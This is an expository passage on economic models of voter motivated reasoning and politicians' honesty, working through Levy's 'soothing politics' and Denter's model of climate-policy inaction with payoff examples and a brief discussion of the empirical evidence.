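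A reader's choice of newspaper affects little except what she reads, but voters jointly choose a policy that all of them must live with, so what they want to believe can depend on what they expect politicians to do. Voters' feelings need not make politicians less honest. Grillo (2014), in *Reference Dependence and Politicians' Credibility*, models candidates who make claims about their own quality. In the model, voters who are not loss averse can't believe any of the claims. If voters are loss averse, meaning that a disappointment hurts them more than an equal pleasant surprise pleases them, the candidates can reveal their quality fully.

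Levy (2014), in *Soothing politics*, shows that the same feelings can also support two opposite outcomes. Voters receive information about a problem and can ignore it if it would spoil their optimism. In the earlier working paper, Levy (2010) points out that ignoring it does almost no harm to an individual voter in a large election, as in Kahan's argument. Politicians know what the problem requires, but they want to win.

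If voters ignore bad news, a politician who proposes a painful reform gets no credit, because few people think the reform is necessary. Politicians then avoid reforms that would reveal how bad things are, and their reassuring policies, which Levy calls soothing, give voters no reason to worry. If voters accept bad news, they reward politicians who act on it. Once voters expect sensible policies, bad news frightens them less, so they have less reason to ignore it.

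Each side's honesty makes the other's more worthwhile, so the two are strategic complements. When this feedback is strong enough, the honest and soothing outcomes are both equilibria for the same voters, with the same wish to stay optimistic. A country can therefore move from the honest outcome to the soothing one and get stuck there without any change in preferences. To predict how voters would respond to bad news, a politician would need to know both their preferences and what they expect from the government.

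### Climate policy and trust in government

*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) gives an exact condition for a similar pair of equilibria. Climate change is either mild or severe. Two candidates know which it is, and each promises either a climate policy or no action. Voters have only imperfect evidence, and the future they expect affects how they feel now. To feel better, they can treat a piece of evidence as worthless or conclusive.

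Two numbers describe the stakes. Severe climate change costs everyone Δ even with the right policy, and failing to act on it costs a further β. An unnecessary climate policy costs 1. With Δ = 0.4 and β = 2, a voter's payoffs are:

| | Climate change is mild | Climate change is severe |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | −2.4 |
| Climate policy | −1 | −0.4 |

Suppose a voter thinks that the government is certain to adopt the climate policy. She is better off believing that climate change is severe, because −0.4 is better than −1. If she believed it was mild, she would have to think that the country was paying for nothing. If she expects no action, believing in severe climate change makes her feel much worse, −2.4 instead of 0, so she dismisses the evidence for it. In general, she accepts bad news only if the probability she gives to the climate policy is above

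(β + Δ)/(β + 1),

which is 0.8 here. If Δ is more than 1, the threshold is above 1 and no expectation about policy can make her accept it.

Now suppose voters trust the government to do what the facts require. Those with alarming evidence expect a climate policy, those with reassuring evidence expect no action, and both groups accept their evidence. Since the evidence is right more often than not, a majority would vote for the correct policy. Both candidates promise that policy, because one who promised anything else would lose.

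Suppose instead that voters expect no action whatever the facts are. They then all dismiss alarming evidence. If the prior probability of severe climate change is 0.2, voters who received such evidence still put it at 0.2, but a voter needs a belief above 1/3 to support the climate policy. A candidate who proposed the policy would lose, so neither candidate does, and the voters' expectation proves correct. Both equilibria exist when Δ is at most 1, but only the one with inaction exists when Δ is above 1.

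Denter's trusting voter treats her forecast of government policy as fixed while she interprets the evidence. If she could choose both beliefs together, she would choose mild climate change and no action, which is worth 0 to her, over severe climate change and the right policy, which is worth −0.4. The honest equilibrium therefore requires voters to have settled expectations about government policy, not just a general sense that the government is competent.

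Giving politicians better motives doesn't guarantee honesty. Denter finds that candidates who care enough about welfare can sustain an honest equilibrium even when Δ is above 1. But inaction is still an equilibrium, because a candidate who proposes a climate policy while the other promises inaction loses and changes nothing.

Increasing the penalty for self-deception works better. In one extension, the penalty grows the further voters distort the strength of the evidence. Voters then accept overwhelming bad news almost as a Bayesian would and mainly play down moderately strong evidence. If the penalty is large enough, the candidates act on what they know. The reaction of government supporters to Partygate fits this version.

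Denter suggests that calling climate change a catastrophe may backfire, because it amounts to telling voters that Δ is large. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who said they cared a great deal about climate change rose from 36% in 2016 to 44% in 2018 and fell to 37% in 2023, while terms such as "climate emergency" became more common. This is weak evidence of a backfire, because much else happened in those years, including a pandemic.

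Denter also compared 19 countries and found that those whose citizens had more confidence in the national government scored higher on an index of climate performance. A country one standard deviation higher on confidence scored about half a standard deviation higher on the index, and the relationship remained after Denter controlled for oil reserves and exposure to climate risk. The model predicts this result, but good government could produce both public confidence and effective climate policy without any self-deception among voters. Testing the mechanism would require changing what people expect the government to do and seeing whether they become more willing to believe the same bad news.
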